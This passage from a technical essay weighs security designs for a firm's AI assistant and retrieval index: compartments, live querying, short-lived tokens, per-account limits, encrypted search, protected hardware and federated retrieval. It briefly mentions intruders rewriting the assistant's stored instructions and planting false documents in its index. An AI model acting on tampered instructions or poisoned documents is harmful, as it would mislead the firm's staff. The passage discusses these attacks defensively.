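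The assistant may be the shared point of failure that firms most easily overlook. If one program searches all four indexes so that Ana can ask about everything at once, an intruder who takes it over gets access to all four. To keep the compartments separate, the firm has to run four copies with separate logins, and Ana has to choose which one to use.

Smaller indexes can give better answers. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the same 500 questions about a fictional company's documents while increasing the collection from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The relevant documents were there from the start. A keyword index scored 50.5 out of 100 on the full collection and 55.2 on about a quarter of it. Ana would therefore get slightly better answers if she searched the right compartment, but none if she searched the wrong one. If a wrong choice scores zero, she has to choose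 correctly about 91 percent of the time to match the score on the full collection. Questions that need documents from two compartments would do worse.

### Asking the source systems instead of copying them

If the assistant queries the 12 stores live, there is no second copy to steal, but an intruder can still steal the tokens, so the damage depends on how quickly the firm cancels them. At 2 kilobytes per chunk, the text of an index of 12 million chunks comes to 24 gigabytes, which an intruder can copy in a little over three minutes on a one-gigabit connection. An intruder with stolen tokens has to request documents from the stores. At 5,000 documents an hour, a firm that cancels the tokens after ten hours loses 50,000 documents. If it takes ten days, it loses all 1.2 million, the same as with a central copy.

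GoSearch, which sells live search, says there is "nothing to steal" from its search layer because the layer holds nothing. That may be true of documents, but there are still credentials to steal. Live search does need less powerful credentials than copying. According to Microsoft, setting up its ready-made copying connectors requires administrator access to the source, such as a Google Workspace Super Admin account, while setting up a live connector doesn't. Microsoft also describes its live connectors as read-only, so an intruder couldn't use them to change files.

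The most direct comparison of the two designs comes from Glean, which sells one of them. *Context makes the Coworker* reports a test of the same AI agent on about 175 office tasks, connected either to Glean's central index or to the ordinary live connectors for Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and similar systems. Graders preferred the answers from the index about 2.5 times as often as those from the live connectors. The model processed 30 percent more text with the live connectors, which raises the cost, and nearly twice as much when they produced the more correct answer. Some of the gap came from faults in particular connectors, which suppliers can fix. Glean chose the tasks, so the index's true advantage is probably smaller.

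Other studies tested agents that had no index and had to look through files one by one. Wang and colleagues found that such an agent scored slightly higher than the keyword index on 1,144 documents (77.4 against 74.7) but much lower on the full collection (30.7 against 50.5). The agent also processed 39 to 60 times as much text per question. On the full collection, it reached its limit of 80 model calls per question on 31 percent of questions.

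The model in that test was fairly small. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), who created the collection, used GPT-5.4 in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* and found a narrower gap. The agent answered 60.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 68.8 percent for the keyword index and 51.4 percent for an index of embeddings. The agent's answers were more complete on average, but it could take up to ten minutes per question, while either index took a few seconds. *Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services, reports that agents with only keyword search tools reached over 90 percent of the performance of ordinary RAG. That may not hold for very large collections, because the agent's score fell as Wang and colleagues added documents.

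These results are close to a worst case for live querying, because most business systems already have a search index. In *AgenticRAG*, Microsoft researchers let a model use existing search repeatedly, open documents and look for passages inside them. It answered 92 percent of a set of financial questions correctly, within two points of its score when it received the right evidence directly. But a company's existing search may itself be a central index, so this shows only that an assistant doesn't need another one.

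### Smaller tokens and lower limits

IDPro's *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, a reference article for identity specialists, recommends tokens that expire soon, grant little access, and work only for the program that received them. A token limited to one folder would have done far less harm at Vercel than one with "Allow All" permissions. A token tied to one program is useless to a thief who copies it without taking that program's private key. The article acknowledges that many organisations may not be ready to tie tokens to programs or cancel them in real time.

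Short token lifetimes protect documents that few employees can open more than widely shared ones. Suppose tokens last an hour and 5 percent of the firm's staff have used the assistant in the past hour. A thief who copies the stored tokens once gets those people's access. If 20 employees can open a document, the chance that at least one of them has a live token is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. If only three can open it, the chance is 14 percent. With tokens that last for months, both chances would be near 100 percent.

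Short-lived tokens limit the damage only if the thief can't obtain new ones. Many programs store a long-lived credential for renewing tokens, and a thief who steals it can keep renewing them. An intruder who stays inside the assistant for a month can also collect new tokens as staff use it.

In *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) propose a standard that would let a company's login service decide which program may reach which system. They point out that the login service currently can't see when one application connects to another. That is how a single Vercel employee could connect an outside AI tool. Under the draft, the login service signs a statement naming the user, the program and the target system, and the program exchanges it for a token. The target system can still refuse. The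 Model Context Protocol documentation describes the statement as short-lived, and the user sees no consent screen. The drawback is that even more would depend on the login service's security, because anyone who stole its signing key could issue such statements for any employee.

If the assistant acts with Ana's rights, a fault while it answers her can expose only the 80,000 documents she can open. This design rules out a shared index built in advance, and it offers much less protection if someone steals everybody's tokens at once.

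The firm can also limit how many documents one account can use in a day. An employee who sends 20 prompts a month, each using ten documents, needs 200 documents a month. With a limit of 100 a day, a thief who uses Ana's account for 20 days gets at most 2,000 documents, or 2.5 percent of what it can open. But the thief might need only ten documents to find out which clients plan to sell a business. The limit also fails if an intruder reads the database directly, as at McKinsey, or spreads the requests over many stolen accounts. Researchers have hardly tested such measures. Of the papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 31 of the 64 on attacks concern effects across many questions, such as extracting a collection bit by bit, but only 2 of the 56 on defences do.

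### Keeping less, and keeping it apart

The cheapest measure may be to leave the most sensitive documents out of the assistant's index. Suppose 60,000 documents, 5 percent of the total, account for half of the harm a leak could do. Excluding them would halve the expected harm from a breach of the index. The personnel officers and takeover lawyers who need those files would have to search for them by hand, and some may paste them into an outside tool instead. Emails that mention the excluded files will also stay in the index unless the firm removes them too.

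If the firm deletes chats after 90 days, its log after three years holds about 59,000 prompts instead of 720,000. The harm from a breach falls by less, because recent chats are the most damaging. Sure recommends that an assistant's memories also expire and be open to correction, but offers no measurements.

A firm can protect the assistant's standing instructions by storing them where the running program can read but not change them. An intruder in a database like McKinsey's could then no longer rewrite the instructions, but developers would also need longer to change a sentence. Intruders could still plant false documents in the index.

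Ordinary encryption helps when the key is stored separately from the data. If a separate service holds the key and decrypts a chat only for its owner, someone who steals a backup or reads the raw database gets unreadable text. It doesn't help against an intruder who takes over a program that is allowed to request decryption. A separate key for each client would also make deletion easier, because destroying a client's key makes every copy of that client's encrypted documents unreadable, including those in backups. Encryption makes search difficult, however, because ordinary search software needs readable words or embeddings to compare.

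### Searching text that the host cannot read

Several research systems search encrypted documents. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The March review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it as a likely bottleneck for large collections with many users. Ranking encrypted scores is slow, so *GoldenRetriever* (2026) returns every passage above a fixed similarity threshold instead, but its overhead is still substantial compared with ordinary search.

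*Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses two servers, ideally run by competing companies. The firm splits each piece of data into two shares that look random. To hide the code 1011, for example, it gives one server a random code, 0110, and the other 1101, which differs from 0110 wherever the original has a 1. Neither share reveals anything on its own, but together the servers can compute how similar a question is to each document.

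A simple version of encrypted search takes about nine minutes and 88 gigabytes of traffic per question for a million documents. Spruce replaces each embedding with a 128-bit code, which takes much less computation to compare. The servers use the codes to find a few hundred to 2,000 candidates, and the user's computer ranks those properly. It then fetches the best documents without revealing which ones it chose. On collections of 383,000 to 5.42 million documents, a search took 0.21 to 2.97 seconds and kept 95.2 to 97.8 percent of the ranking quality of an unencrypted search. Skipping unlikely parts of the collection cut the search time to between 0.06 and 1.09 seconds but slightly lowered the quality.

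The example firm's index has 12 million chunks. Scaling up Hua and Xiao's figure for 10 million chunks gives about 5.8 seconds and a gigabyte of traffic per search, which is tolerable but slow. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests encrypting only the sensitive part of a collection. The firm's 60,000 most sensitive documents contain 600,000 chunks, for which the same scaling gives about 0.3 seconds per search.

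The guarantee assumes that both servers follow the rules and that their operators don't cooperate. An administrator at the firm with logins to both would break that assumption, just as a shared administrator breaks the separation between compartments. The servers also see which documents become candidates, and from this Hua and Xiao could recover a weak signal about which documents are related. Hua and Xiao treat the user's side as trusted, so Spruce protects the firm from its hosting companies but not from a thief with Ana's password.

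Encrypted search also doesn't protect the passages while the model reads them. According to *OTRO* (2026), cryptographic methods are too slow for running a model interactively, and protected hardware is the most practical option today.

Confidential computing hardware encrypts a program's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works on current chips. The processor and the graphics chip each produce a signed report of what they are running, which a customer can check remotely. The graphics chip releases its keys only after both checks succeed. Prompts, answers and the model then stay protected in memory and on the links between chips.

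Trusted execution environments add little overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran a complete RAG system, including its document database, inside Intel's version and found it 6 to 7 percent slower. *MemTrust* (2026) measured 15 to 20 percent longer delays for graph searches on AMD's version, so a search that took 50 milliseconds would take about 60.

The customer has to trust the chip makers and the program inside. An attacker could have exploited McKinsey's flaw just as easily on protected hardware, because the faulty web service would have been part of the protected program. The hardware is more useful against a curious or compromised supplier. It could also let customers check some of a supplier's promises. If the signed report identifies a program known to store nothing, a customer like Notion would have better evidence than a contract provides.

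Federated retrieval leaves the documents in separate stores, searches each one locally and combines only the results. In Lane's *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (2026), protected hardware combines the results and writes the answer, so even a compromised server shouldn't see the passages. Federated retrieval avoids a central copy of the documents, but some part of the system still has to reach every store. *FD-RAG* (2026) notes that existing federated search depends on central coordination, and that systems that also train models jointly have high communication overhead.

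### The designs side by side

| Design | What it limits | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four compartments | Documents lost in one break-in, to 300,000 | The average loss, and anything all four share | Four systems to run, and harder questions across them |
| Live querying | The second copy of the documents | Tokens and chats | Slower answers, more text for the model, uneven search |
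| Short, narrow, bound tokens | How long and how far a stolen token works | New tokens, if the intruder stays inside | Changes to many connected systems |
| Acting with the user's rights | A fault's reach, to one person's documents | Everyone's tokens, if stolen together | No shared index built in advance |
| Daily limits per account | The number of documents taken | A few well-chosen ones, and the raw database | Delays for heavy users |
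| Keys held separately | Stolen backups and raw data | Anything a hijacked program may decrypt | Managing keys, and text that is hard to search |
| Instructions stored apart | Control over answers | Documents, tokens and chats | Slower changes |
| Deleting old chats | The log of use | Recent chats | Lost history |
| Leaving sources out | The most sensitive documents | Everything else, including mentions of them | Searching by hand |
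| Encrypted search | What hosting companies can read | The firm's own accounts and programs | About 0.2 to 3 seconds per search, and two hosts |
| Protected hardware | What the host can read while a program runs | Flaws in the program | About 6 to 20 percent more time |
| Federated retrieval | The central copy | The coordinator's access to each store | Communication, and a more complex system |

Most of the evidence for these designs concerns speed and answer quality. None of the tests measured how often intruders get in, so the 2 percent risk for every store and index is still a guess, and the tests don't show whether four small indexes would each be as well defended as one large one. The comparisons of central and live search rely on Glean's test and on an invented company's documents. The case for daily limits, short-lived tokens and deleting chats rests on arithmetic and on what went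 wrong at companies that lacked them.
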